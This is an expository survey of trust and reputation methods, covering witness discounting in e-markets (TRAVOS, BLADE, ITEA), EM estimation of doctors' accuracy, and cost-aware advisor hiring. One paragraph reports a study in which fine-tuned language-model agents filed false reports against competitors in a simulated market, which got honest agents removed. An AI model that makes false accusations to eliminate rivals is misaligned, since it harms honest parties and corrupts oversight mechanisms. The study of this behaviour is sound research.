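*An Investigation into Trust & Reputation for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations* (Teacy, 2005) gives the example of a buyer that needs web content and is choosing between two sellers. The buyer has had 18 good deals and 11 bad ones with the established seller, so the formulas above give an estimate of 0.61. It has had three good deals and no bad ones with the newer seller, which gives Beta(4, 1) and an estimate of 0.80.

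The margin is 0.2 and the confidence threshold is 0.95. The buyer's confidence is 0.98 for the established seller, so the buyer needs no advice. For the newer seller, the buyer's confidence is the probability of a value above 0.6 under Beta(4, 1), which is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87. This is below the threshold, so the buyer asks three witnesses.

| Witness | Report (good, bad) | Mean of report | Deals after similar reports (good, bad) | ρ | Counts after adjustment |
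|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 46 | 0.25 | 11, 4 | 0.005 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| B | 4, 1 | 0.71 | 22, 10 | 0.78 | 2.52, 0.76 |
| C | 3, 0 | 0.80 | 18, 8 | 0.74 | 2.06, 0.18 |

If the buyer simply added the reports to its own three deals, it would have 25 good deals and 47 bad ones. The estimate would fall to 0.35, and the buyer would choose the established seller because of Witness A alone.

But A has given reports between 0.2 and 0.4 before, and 11 of the 15 deals that followed went well. The posterior for the success rate after such reports is Beta(12, 5), with only half a percent of its probability between 0.2 and 0.4, so the buyer gives A's 61 claimed deals almost no weight. The buyer now counts 7.59 good deals and 0.95 bad ones, an estimate of 0.82, and chooses the newer seller. The buyer's confidence has risen to about 0.94, still slightly below the threshold.

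A's reports are a poor guide for this buyer whether A is a competitor lying about the seller or a customer the seller really does treat worse than others. TRAVOS handles both cases in the same way, so the buyer never has to decide whether A is lying.

The check compares only average outcomes, so it can miss a witness whose reports don't distinguish between sellers. Suppose half of a buyer's deals succeed and a witness reports 500 good deals and 500 bad ones about every seller. The outcomes match the reports on average, so ρ approaches 1. The buyer then adds a thousand counts averaging 0.5 to every seller's record, which makes all the sellers look alike.

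### TRAVOS against the Beta Reputation System

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the filtered version of the Beta Reputation System in a simulated market with 20 witnesses and 101 sellers, whose success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Honest witnesses reported their true counts, noisy ones added random errors, and liars reported one minus the success rate they had seen. The buyer had never dealt with the sellers it was judging. Teacy and colleagues measured the average gap between estimated and true success rates over 50 runs.

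The curves show these errors, and two reference points for them are easy to calculate. A buyer who guesses 0.5 for every seller has an average error of 0.25, and one who believes a liar completely has an error of 0.50.

| Witnesses | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 honest | both systems beat the constant guess |
| 10 honest, 10 lying | both beat the constant guess; TRAVOS improves as it checks more reports, the Beta system doesn't |
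| 20 lying | both do worse than the constant guess, TRAVOS less so |
| 10 honest, 10 noisy | TRAVOS is generally more accurate |
| 20 noisy | the Beta system is slightly better until TRAVOS has about ten checked outcomes per witness |

The result for ten liars and ten honest witnesses is the strongest argument for checking outcomes. Without an honest majority, a filter based on agreement has no basis for separating liars from honest witnesses, while TRAVOS can still do so by comparing their reports with later outcomes.

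TRAVOS's failure against 20 liars is more surprising, since the method is supposed to discard bad reports. Part of the reason is that a witness with no history starts at ρ = 0.2, the share of a flat prior that falls in one bin, and these small amounts of trust add up across many witnesses. Suppose 20 unknown liars each claim 10 good deals and 90 bad ones with a seller whose true success rate is 0.9. After the adjustment, each adds only 0.41 good deals and 0.93 bad ones, but together they bring the estimate down to 0.32. The formula treats them as 20 independent witnesses, but liars with a common interest are not independent.

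When a buyer has some experience of its own but is still learning which witnesses to trust, adding their reports can temporarily make its estimates worse than using its own deals alone. This happened when half the witnesses were lying and the buyer had only ten checked outcomes per witness, but not when it had 20.

### Reinterpreting a biased witness

TRAVOS can at most ignore a bad witness. But a witness who always reports the opposite of the truth is as informative as an honest one, once the buyer knows about the habit. The negative weights in the pooling formula use the same principle.

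*Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) presents BLADE, a system built on this idea. For each witness, BLADE learns the probability of each rating given what the seller did. In the paper's example, a buyer has received nine deliveries on time and one late from a seller. A witness gives that seller nine "unsatisfied" ratings and one "satisfied". When the same witness is satisfied nine times out of ten with a seller unknown to the buyer, BLADE infers that the unknown seller is usually late.

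The buyer again applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the buyer has learned that a witness says "satisfied" after 90% of late deliveries and 10% of punctual ones. Each "satisfied" then multiplies the odds of a late delivery by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the witness says "satisfied" equally often in both cases, the factor is 1 and the rating has no effect, so BLADE needs no separate rule for ignoring useless witnesses. The buyer also doesn't need to know why the witness rates late deliveries more favourably. The witness may be lying, or may care more about packaging, which the slow sellers may do better.

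Regan and colleagues tested BLADE on 11 sellers known to the buyer and 11 unknown ones, with 20 witnesses who either told the truth or reported the exact opposite. As the share of liars grew, the errors of TRAVOS and the Beta Reputation System increased, but BLADE's stayed the same. When the bad witnesses instead made random errors, BLADE did no better than the other two, because such errors have no consistent pattern that would let it reinterpret the reports.

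BLADE works best against a liar who reverses every report. Real witnesses may lie about only some sellers, and a witness who notices that a buyer is reversing the reports can mislead that buyer by telling the truth. Reinterpreting reports also takes more evidence than discounting them, because the buyer has to know what a witness says after both good and bad deals. In Regan and colleagues' example, the buyer has seen only one late delivery. Discounting is safer when records are short, and reversing the reports becomes worthwhile once a witness has a long and consistent record.

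### A simpler rule for weighting witnesses

TRAVOS and BLADE both model how witnesses behave. Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles (2019), in *Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish*, asked whether a buyer needs such a model at all. Their method, ITEA, comes from a branch of learning theory called prediction with expert advice. Each of K witnesses gives an estimate f between 0 and 1 of a seller's success rate. All witnesses start with equal weights, and the buyer takes the weighted average of their estimates. It deals with the seller who has the highest average and records the outcome o as 1 or 0. Then it updates each witness's weight for that seller:

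new weight = old weight × exp(−η(f − o)²)

The learning rate η is √(8 ln K / T) for K witnesses and T rounds, or about 0.86 with 100 witnesses and 50 rounds. Suppose one witness rates a seller 0.9, another rates the same seller 0.1, and the deal succeeds. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, so the second witness's weight falls to half that of the first after one deal.

The theory guarantees that, over T rounds with K witnesses, the buyer's total squared error exceeds that of the best witness by at most √(T ln K / 2), however the witnesses change their behaviour. With 100 witnesses and 50 rounds, this bound is about 11, and the largest possible total error is 50. The bound is too loose to be much use for short runs, so the case for ITEA depends on simulations.

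Parhizkar and colleagues gave the buyer ten sellers, with success rates drawn at random from 0.1 to 0.9, and 100 witnesses. They counted the share of failed deals on the way to 50 good ones. A buyer who always chose the best of the ten sellers would still fail about 14% of the time, so that is roughly the best any method can do. These are some of the results when 90% of the witnesses were dishonest:

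| What the dishonest witnesses report | Failed deals: ITEA | Failed deals: TRAVOS | Estimation error: ITEA | Estimation error: TRAVOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random values for about half the sellers | 15.0% | 16.0% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| random values for every seller | 16.8% | 16.9% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| every seller is terrible | 15.3% | 15.3% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| every seller is perfect | 15.9% | 14.5% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
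| every good seller is terrible, the truth about the rest | 61.6% | 58.9% | 0.33 | 0.27 |

ITEA's estimates are often much less accurate than TRAVOS's, but it chooses sellers about as well. If 90 witnesses call every seller terrible, they lower all the estimates by a similar amount, and the best seller still has the highest estimate. Errors in the estimates lead to a worse choice only when they change the order of the sellers. TRAVOS is better for a buyer who needs the actual success rate, for example to decide how much insurance to take out.

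ITEA was also about 50 times faster than TRAVOS, and it doesn't have to store old reports. But MET, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a good set of witnesses, had fewer failures than ITEA when the lying witnesses called every seller terrible or every seller perfect. The buyer chose sellers only on the witnesses' advice, so the comparison leaves out the part of TRAVOS that determines when the buyer asks for advice.

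The same study raises doubts about much of the earlier evidence, because earlier papers often tested methods on one fixed set of sellers. Parhizkar and colleagues found particular sets of ten sellers on which TRAVOS did far worse than ITEA and MET, although the three were about equal on average. A test on one fixed set can therefore make almost any method look best.

*Combining Direct Trust and Indirect Trust in Multi-Agent Systems* (Parhizkar, Nikravan et al., 2020) tested how much a buyer's own experience adds to witness reports, using a market with ten sellers, ten witnesses and 14 kinds of dishonest witness. A buyer with no witnesses failed in 23.2% of its deals on the way to 500 good ones, or about 150 failures, compared with about 80 for a buyer who knew the best seller from the start. The extra failures came from trying out worse sellers, and witnesses can prevent most of them. Even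 when 80% of the witnesses gave random values for about half the sellers, a buyer using ITEA to learn from witness reports alone failed in only 15.2% of its deals, and adding its own experience brought no improvement.

A buyer's own experience helped most when witnesses changed their behaviour over time. The best way to include it was to weight the witnesses by exp(−0.1n) after n deals with a seller, which halves their influence about every seven deals. With this rule, ITEA had 38 significant wins and 5 significant losses against the other three systems, while TRAVOS had 9 wins and 35 losses.

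### Lies that prevent their own detection

Almost every method fails in the last row of the table, where witnesses slander only the good sellers. Suppose the best seller has a success rate of 0.9 and the best of the poor sellers has 0.4. Eight of ten witnesses claim that all their deals with the good seller failed, but tell the truth about the poor one. If the buyer weights all witnesses equally, it estimates the good seller's success rate at about 0.25, so it chooses the poor seller. Its deals there confirm what the slanderers reported about that seller. Because the buyer never deals with the good seller, no outcome contradicts their lies.

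In the 2020 simulations, ITEA failed in 55% of deals when 80% of the witnesses behaved like this. With the exp(−0.1n) rule, the failure rate was still 51%, because the rule reduces the witnesses' influence only on sellers that the buyer has already tried. Taking a plain average of the buyer's own estimate and the witnesses' lowered the rate to 30%. An untried seller starts at 0.5 in the buyer's own records, which lifts the good seller's combined estimate to about 0.37, so a little bad luck with the poor seller is enough to make the buyer try the good one. Ignoring the witnesses was better still, with a failure rate of 23%.

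HABIT, a successor to BLADE, did far better than all the other systems on this kind of slander but worse than them in every other setting of the 2019 study. This would fit the idea that reinterpretation helps when lies are systematic, though Parhizkar and colleagues suspect that HABIT's strength actually comes from how it uses the buyer's own experience.

Missing outcomes can also distort a score when a buyer does deal with everyone. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) analyses a source whose lies come to light only some of the time. If the source lies with probability u and each lie has a probability γ of detection, its trust score settles at

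(1 − u) / (1 − (1 − γ)u)

A source that is honest 60% of the time, with a quarter of its lies detected, ends up with a score of 0.86. More data doesn't help, because the undetected lies never enter the record. A buyer who knows γ can solve the formula for u and correct the score. If detection requires a purchase, more tolerant buyers catch more lies because they buy more.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that pools the ratings software agents give to tools, data sources and each other. In simulations, the way agents chose partners strongly affected how well they identified agents that always gave wrong answers. Agents that chose partners at random did so almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 combines the share of bad agents caught with the share of accusations that are correct). Choosing in proportion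 to reputation scored 0.94. A strict filter that excluded every agent with a poor rating scored only 0.07, because excluded agents received no further ratings and too little evidence accumulated against them. A reputation system therefore needs some exploration, in which agents continue to deal with badly rated partners.

Cairn doesn't learn which raters to believe, so it fails when too many of them lie. In its simulations, slander did almost no damage until the slanderers approached half of all raters, at which point nearly every honest agent got a bad rating. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) suggests that a majority may be easy to obtain. It examines ERC-8004, a public registry where AI agents receive ratings on several blockchains. On one of them, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings, an average of 387 each. Anyone controlling 39 of those accounts would have a majority of reviewers.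 But that many ratings per reviewer would be plenty for a check like the one in TRAVOS, if the registry also recorded how later deals turned out.

Witnesses may also change what they report once they know that reports have consequences. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let language-model agents report competitors for breaking the rules of a simulated market, with removal as the penalty. Half the agents had been fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, or instructed to win at all costs. In two of the three environments, the fine-tuned agents filed false reports against competitors, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Nothing in the fine-tuned agents' training concerned reporting.

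The remedy is a reliability score for each reporter, based on a language-model judge's verdict on each report. A false report lowers the score more than a true one raises it, and the penalty grows with each repetition. At the same rate of correct removals, the best version removed half as many good agents as the simple rule. Ordinary Beta counts would be too lenient to deter lying, because a reporter who files three true reports for every false one keeps a score near 0.75 indefinitely, which is a correct estimate of their reliability. The harsher score deters lying better but no longer gives the probability that the next report is true, so a system that also pools reports needs to keep the plain counts.

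## Doctors whose accuracy is inferred from one another's labels

Unlike a buyer in an online market, who eventually finds out how each deal went, a hospital that asks several doctors to read the same scan may never find out who was right, because a patient who seems healthy goes home without the biopsy that would settle it. But the hospital can see which doctors tend to agree with each other, and under the right conditions that is enough to estimate how reliable each one is.

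The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). In its example, five anaesthetists worked from a standard form to grade the health of 45 patients awaiting surgery. They used a four-point scale, and nobody knew the correct grades. The first anaesthetist graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart, so each patient has seven ratings. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) describes these data and analyses them again.

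### Guessing the labels and the error rates in turn

If the hospital knew the correct labels, it could count each doctor's mistakes. If it knew how often each doctor makes mistakes, it could pool their answers to work out the labels. It knows neither, so it starts from a guess and alternates:

1. Guess the label of every case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each doctor's error rates.
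3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability of each label for each case.
4. Estimate the error rates again, counting each case in proportion to those probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this *expectation-maximization*, or EM. Each round makes the observed ratings at least as probable under the model as before, but the estimates may settle at a local maximum of that probability rather than the highest one.

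One pass is short enough to do by hand. Three radiologists say whether each of five scans shows a fracture:

| Scan | A | B | C | Majority verdict | Verdict after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes (0.71) |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | no (0.71) |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes (0.71) |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no | no (0.71) |
| 5 | yes | no | no | no | **yes (0.58)** |

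A agrees with the majority verdict 4 times out of 5, and B and C agree 3 times each. With a flat prior, the trust estimates are 5/7 = 0.71 for A and 4/7 = 0.57 for B and C.

Recomputing the verdicts with the pooling formula changes only one of the five, the verdict on scan 5. There, A's "yes" multiplies the odds of a fracture by 0.71/0.29 = 2.5, and the two "no" answers divide them by 1.33 × 1.33 = 1.78. The odds come to 1.41, a probability of 0.58, so the verdict changes from "no" to "yes".

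The new verdict changes the scores as well. A now has 5 right out of 5, and B and C have only 2 each:

| Trust estimates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| scored against the majority | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| scored again, verdicts taken as certain | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| scored again, verdicts weighted by probability | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The estimates in the middle row are very overconfident, since the verdict on scan 5 is only 58% likely to be right. Step 4 avoids this by crediting A with 0.58 of a right answer on scan 5 and B and C with 0.42 each, and it scores the other scans the same way. The expected number of right answers is then 3.44 for A and 2.42 each for B and C. All three estimates fall because the first scores treated the majority label as correct.

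Further passes with the same flat prior bring all three estimates down to 0.50. This is a sensible answer because the radiologists never all agreed, and three people tossing coins would go five scans without a unanimous verdict about a quarter of the time. Five scans are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to learn anything about the radiologists.

With plenty of cases the method does much better, even from a bad start. In the earlier example, the advisors had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and scoring against the majority left the system stuck at 79% accuracy. Starting from the same poor estimates of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76, EM at first gives the good advisor a 31% chance of being right when the other two disagree with it. This rises to 41% on the next pass and to just over half by the sixth, so the system begins to choose the good advisor's answer in these cases. Dawid and Skene describe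 the algorithm as "slow but sure", and here the estimates then gradually approach 0.9 and 0.6, raising accuracy to 90%.

### Doctors who err in different directions

A single reliability hides what kind of mistake a doctor makes. One radiologist may miss fractures and another may see fractures that aren't there, and a "yes" from the first is stronger evidence. Dawid and Skene therefore give each doctor an *error matrix*, which holds the probability of every possible answer for every possible true label. If πₖ is the share of patients whose true grade is k, then the probability that a particular patient has grade k is proportional to

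πₖ × (product, over the patient's ratings, of the probability that this doctor gives this rating to a patient of grade k)

With four grades, each matrix has 12 free numbers. The five anaesthetists' matrices and the four shares together have 63, which must be estimated from 315 ratings. Most of those ratings concern the two common grades, so there is very little evidence about the rare ones.

Pullin and colleagues added a prior that treats every anaesthetist as right about 60% of the time, with the weight of eight earlier ratings for each true grade. In their analysis, the first anaesthetist recognises grade 1 patients 86% of the time and puts 10% of them in grade 2. Most mistakes by the five anaesthetists are one grade out. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model gives a single grade a probability close to 1. For one of the others, it gives grade 2 a probability of 0.61 and grade 1 0.39.

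The original 1979 solution used no prior, and it graded four of the 45 patients differently from the later analysis. One of them received five ratings of 3 and two of 4. The later analysis gives grade 3 a probability of 97%, but the original solution assigned grade 4 because of how it treated the second anaesthetist's ratings. This anaesthetist gave a 4 to only three patients, and the original solution put those three and no others in grade 4. It therefore estimated that this anaesthetist never gives a 4 to a grade 3 patient. Once that estimate is zero, a single 4 from this anaesthetist rules out grade 3, regardless of the other ratings. Even a weak prior prevents this by keeping every estimated error rate above zero.

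For another of the four patients, the first anaesthetist gave a 2 on all three occasions, while the other four anaesthetists gave three 3s and a 4. The later analysis gives a rating of 2 a probability of 87%. It counts the first anaesthetist's three readings as three separate opinions, which is reasonable only if one person's mistakes on the same form are unrelated from one month to the next, but someone who misreads a form once is quite likely to misread it again.

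### What makes it possible to learn from agreement

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, set out what this kind of learning needs when questions have two equally likely answers. Write each expert's *edge* over chance as θ = 2p − 1, where p is the reliability. A perfect expert has an edge of 1, a coin tosser has 0, and someone who is always wrong has −1. If two experts make their mistakes independently, then

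2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = θ₁ × θ₂

Call the left-hand side C. With three experts there are three such equations, and they can be solved for each edge:

θ_A² = C_AB × C_AC / C_BC

For example, experts A, B and C might have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, so C_AB and C_AC are both 0.16. B and C agree with each other on 52%, so C_BC is 0.04. Without using correct answers or repeated passes, this gives θ_A² = 0.64, so A has an edge of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.9.

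The formula depends on three conditions:

- The experts' errors are independent once the truth is given.
- At least three experts have an edge other than zero.
- The average edge is positive, so the experts as a whole are better than chance.

Two experts aren't enough to infer each one's accuracy, because how often they agree determines only the product of their edges over chance. For example, an expert who is always right and one who is right 74% of the time agree exactly as often as two experts who are right 80% and 90% of the time.

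The third condition is there because the formula gives θ², and a square has two roots. Suppose that every true label is the opposite of what the system believes and every reliability p is really 1 − p. The three experts above would then have reliabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The chance that all three agree was

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34

and in the mirror version the same two terms appear in the opposite order. Every other pattern of answers also keeps its probability. No amount of data can separate the two solutions, because they predict exactly the same data. For the five scans, the mirror solution turns the verdicts after one pass into no, yes, no, yes, no, and gives A a reliability of 0.29 instead of 0.71.

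Choosing between them requires an assumption or a fact from outside the labels. People usually assume that most doctors are better than chance. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) builds in this assumption by starting every annotator with an error matrix close to that of a perfect one. EM then converges to the nearby solution instead of its mirror image. This starting point also fitted held-out data better than the best of 30 random ones. In screening, a known disease rate would also settle the choice. If about 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital can reject a solution in which 99% do.

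Independence is a more dangerous assumption because the data can look orderly even when the assumption is false. Suppose the two weaker experts in the example copy each other, so that C_BC is 1 while C_AB and C_AC are still 0.16. The formula now gives each copier an edge of 1, or a reliability of 1, and gives the good expert an edge of 0.16, or a reliability of 0.58. This ranks the good expert last, and collecting more cases increases the system's confidence in the wrong ranking.

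Partial copying is common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. People can also make correlated errors without communicating. Godefroy, in *On the viability of crowdsourcing NLP annotations in healthcare*, had 451 online workers mark the names of diseases in 10,000 sentences from drug labels. The workers tended to miss the same names, probably because many of them skimmed the text to earn more per hour. Weighting the workers by EM still found more of the names than majority voting did, with about the same share of false marks. But it can't recover a name that nearly everyone overlooks, and Godefroy warns that a large group of workers who are wrong in the same way would look reliable. The practical solution is to have a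 trusted expert check some cases.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) compares the method with majority voting. It finds that the method's error rate falls exponentially when the model is right, but that majority voting is more robust when the model is wrong because it doesn't rely on estimated weights.

Even when all the conditions hold, weak experts make learning slow. In the example, the second and third experts agree on 52% of questions, and the calculation depends on distinguishing that figure from 50%. It takes 2,500 questions for the difference to reach two standard errors. Bonald and Combes prove that no method can avoid this. The number of cases needed grows with 1/a⁴, where a is roughly the edge of an expert's two best colleagues, so halving that edge requires at least 16 times as many cases. If each expert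 labels only half of the cases, the number needed rises another fourfold, because any two experts then both label only a quarter of them.

### Labelling cases as they arrive

Dawid and Skene's method works on a finished set of ratings, but a screening programme has to label each scan when it comes in and decide how many doctors to ask.

*Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2009) proposed an early online method called IEThresh. For each new case, it asks every expert whose upper confidence bound is above a threshold. Experts score 1 for agreeing with the majority answer and 0 for disagreeing. On datasets such as a standard mushroom dataset, IEThresh reached a given accuracy with less than half as many queries as asking everyone, and less than a third as many as choosing experts at random.

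IEThresh has the usual drawback of scoring experts against the majority, and it can also misrank experts with short records. Its bound adds a multiple of the standard error to the expert's average score, and the standard error is zero for an expert who has always agreed with the majority. After four cases, that expert has a bound of 1, while an expert who agreed on only three of the four has a 95% bound of about 1.55 and so ranks higher. The 95th percentile of a Beta posterior ranks them correctly, with 0.99 for the first expert and 0.92 for the second.

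Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, combine online querying with EM. Their system starts with no information about any expert and never sees a correct label. For each case it does the following:

1. It ranks the experts by their trust estimates. An expert with s right answers out of t has the posterior Beta(s + 1, t − s + 1), where s is itself an estimate.
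2. It asks the top two.
3. It pools their answers into a label and a *confidence*, the probability that the label is correct.
4. If the confidence is below a threshold τ, it asks the next expert on the list and pools again. It stops when the confidence reaches τ or nobody is left to ask.
5. It issues the label.
6. It runs EM on the full history of answers and revises every expert's s.

With more than two possible labels, pooling the experts' opinions requires an assumption about how wrong answers are distributed. Bary and colleagues assume that an expert with trust r who is wrong is equally likely to choose any of the other labels. With five labels, an expert with r = 0.7 contributes a factor of 0.7 to the chosen label and 0.3/4 = 0.075 to each of the others. Two such experts who agree produce a confidence of 0.96, while two who disagree leave each of their labels at 0.43. A third expert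 who backs one of those labels raises it to 0.88, and a fourth who backs the same label raises it to 0.985. A threshold of 0.95 is therefore reached after two opinions if the first two experts agree, and after at least four if they disagree.

The number of labels also matters at the start, when every expert has a trust estimate of 0.5. With five labels, someone who is right half the time does far better than chance, so using a flat prior amounts to assuming that experts beat chance. Two newcomers who agree then give a confidence of 0.80. If there are only two labels, 0.5 is exactly chance, and the confidence stays at 0.5 however many newcomers agree.

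Step 6 is retrospective recalibration, but only of the experts. If EM later estimates that an early label was probably wrong, it lowers the estimated accuracy of the experts who gave that label and raises that of the experts who disagreed. The trust estimates therefore recover from early mistakes, but the issued labels don't change, which suits a setting in which patients have already received their results. A hospital could easily go further and call back patients whose labels now look doubtful, since EM produces a current probability for every old case.

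### Half the queries for the same accuracy

Bary and colleagues tested the system on three datasets with known answers, which they used only to measure accuracy:

| Dataset | Cases | Experts | Labels | Answers per case | Average expert accuracy | Majority vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brain tumour images (glioma) | 34,406 | 6 neural networks | 5 | 6 | 69% | 75% |
| tweets about the weather | 291 | 110 online workers | 4 | 13–20 | 71% | 87% |
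| music clips | 700 | 44 online workers | 10 | 1–7 | 73% | 70% |

None of the experts was a doctor. For the tumour images, Bary and colleagues used neural networks in place of clinicians because they could not find a large set of cases with both clinicians' labels and known answers. They chose networks pre-trained on both general and specialised datasets to imitate differences in expertise.

They drew 100 random streams from each dataset, with 500 images, 194 tweets or 466 clips per stream. They compared the system with an otherwise identical version that asked a fixed number of experts about every case. Adapting the number to the case cut queries by up to 50% at similar accuracy. On the tweets, the fixed version needed 12 experts per case to reach an accuracy of 0.88, while the adaptive one needed 6 on average. That accuracy is slightly higher than the majority vote of all 13 to 20 workers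 who labelled each tweet achieved.

The number of experts consulted fell most in the middle of the range, because there is no room for a reduction when a system asks only one or two experts about each case or needs all of them. The system asked the most experts per case at the start, while the trust estimates were still uncertain, but the number soon dropped and levelled off.

Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the system asked a very large number of experts. This shouldn't happen if the trust estimates are correct and the experts' errors are independent, because the formula would then give a poor expert's answer too little weight to do harm. The drop suggests that at least one of these assumptions failed, so the confidence is better treated as an adjustable setting than as a real probability. Bary and colleagues tried thresholds as high as 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. They recommend starting with a high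 threshold, waiting for the trust estimates to settle, and then adjusting it to balance cost against accuracy.

Giving each expert a single trust estimate is a weakness, particularly for screening. Bary and colleagues chose it because error matrices need many more answers. But the most common tumour type in their images is 72 times as frequent as the rarest, so a network that never recognises the rarest type loses almost no trust. The system then gives that network's answers as much weight on images of the rarest type as on any others.

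### Exploring without trying to

Bary and colleagues compared three ways of ranking the experts. The greedy rule ranks them from highest to lowest trust estimate, but puts experts nobody has asked yet at the top. An upper-confidence rule called AUER favours experts who are either good or little known. The third method orders the experts randomly.

The greedy rule did best on the tumour images. When no correct answers ever arrive, the system can judge experts only by comparing their answers, so it has to ask at least two. Each extra opinion it requests to settle a difficult case also adds to an expert's record. Bary and colleagues call this passive exploration. A greedy rule that asks one expert at a time lacks it, and can settle on a poor expert without finding out. With six experts, passive exploration covers the panel quickly. The rule that untried experts go first brings in all six within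 the first three images. After that, two networks of average accuracy with independent errors would disagree on about half of the images, and a disagreement brings in a third network unless the threshold is very low. Exploring more than this mostly means asking worse experts.

The price is a very uneven workload. Bary and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone does the same amount of work and approaches 1 when one expert does all of it:

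| Dataset | Threshold | Greedy | AUER | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tumour images | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| tumour images | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| tweets | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| tweets | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| music clips | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| music clips | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

If two of the six experts shared all the work equally, the coefficient would be 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. The greedy rule's coefficient at the lower threshold is 0.66, so two networks must have labelled nearly everything. Passive exploration can't have lasted long at this threshold. The system tried the other networks at the start, then kept using the same pair. That worked because six networks with fixed abilities and no absences are quick to compare. With 110 workers who come and go, a few early cases would leave most of them untested.

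Random ranking also spreads the work unevenly on the tweets and clips, because some workers labelled hundreds of items and others only one or two. AUER spreads it better there because it picks rarely available workers when they do appear. In a real hospital, an even workload may be worth some loss of accuracy, because two doctors can't read every scan and trainees need cases to learn from. Bary and colleagues suggest random ranking for groups that mix students with experienced clinicians.

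A fixed pair also brings back the problem of shared errors. Suppose the two top-ranked networks are near copies of each other, each right 70% of the time. They almost always agree, so the system reports a confidence of 0.96 and stops without asking a third expert. EM then raises its accuracy estimates for both networks because they agree so often. Only a third opinion could expose the mistake. Asking one randomly chosen extra expert on every twentieth case would add 0.05 queries per case, and over a few thousand cases it would show whether the pair's agreement is evidence that they are right.

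## Paid advisors when the right answer is never revealed

The online labelling system in the last section asks for another opinion whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold, so it spends as much on a trivial case as on a vital one. A lender or an investor would rather pay for more advice when more money is at stake. The Multi-Advisor Dynamic Decision-Making Method (*MADDM*; Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2023) therefore compares what an advisor charges with what the advisor's answer is worth. It makes a long series of yes/no decisions and never finds out which were right.

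Each decision brings a gain v⁺ if the answer is right and a loss v⁻ if it is wrong. The *stake*, S = v⁺ + v⁻, is the difference between the two results. Each advisor charges a fixed fee per question. For every decision, MADDM goes through these steps:

1. It looks up each advisor's Beta distribution, which starts at Beta(1, 1). The trust estimate is τ = α/(α + β), and the *uncertainty* is θ = 2/(α + β), which starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates.
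2. It draws a value τ′ from the distribution of each advisor it hasn't yet hired for this decision.
3. It uses the draw to estimate what the advisor's answer would be worth, and subtracts the fee.
4. If the best result is above zero, it hires that advisor, hears the answer and returns to step 2 with fresh draws. Otherwise it stops hiring.
5. It pools the answers into a probability for "yes" and one for "no", and chooses the likelier answer.
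6. It credits the advisors who gave the chosen answer and debits the others, by an amount equal to its confidence.
7. It re-scores all its past decisions with the new trust estimates.

### What an answer is worth

To value an advisor in step 3, MADDM works out how far the advisor's answer would move the verdict. Let D₁ be the change in the probability of "yes" if the advisor says "yes", and D₂ the change in the probability of "no" if the advisor says "no", both counted as positive numbers. The estimated value is

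V = (2τ′ − 1) × (D₁ + D₂)/2 × S

The first factor is the advisor's edge over a coin toss, so MADDM never pays for an advisor whose draw is below 0.5.

The true value of the first hire is the average gain from following an advisor of reliability r instead of tossing a coin, which is (r − 0.5) × S. With a stake S of 200, an advisor who is right 60% of the time is worth 20. But if this advisor has a long record, the answer moves the verdict only from 0.5 to 0.6, and MADDM's formula gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = 4. The formula counts the advisor's weakness twice, once in the edge and once in the small movement of the verdict. At a fee of 12, MADDM would not hire an advisor with a long record and a reliability below about 0.67, although hiring pays from 0.56 upwards.

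The formula gives the right value for a new advisor at any drawn reliability, because under MADDM's pooling rule a lone newcomer's answer can move the verdict all the way to 1. Newcomers therefore get an advantage on top of the one Thompson sampling gives them. Against an established advisor with a reliability of 0.8 and the same fee, a newcomer normally wins the draw 20% of the time. Here a draw of 0.68 is enough, so the newcomer wins 32% of the time.

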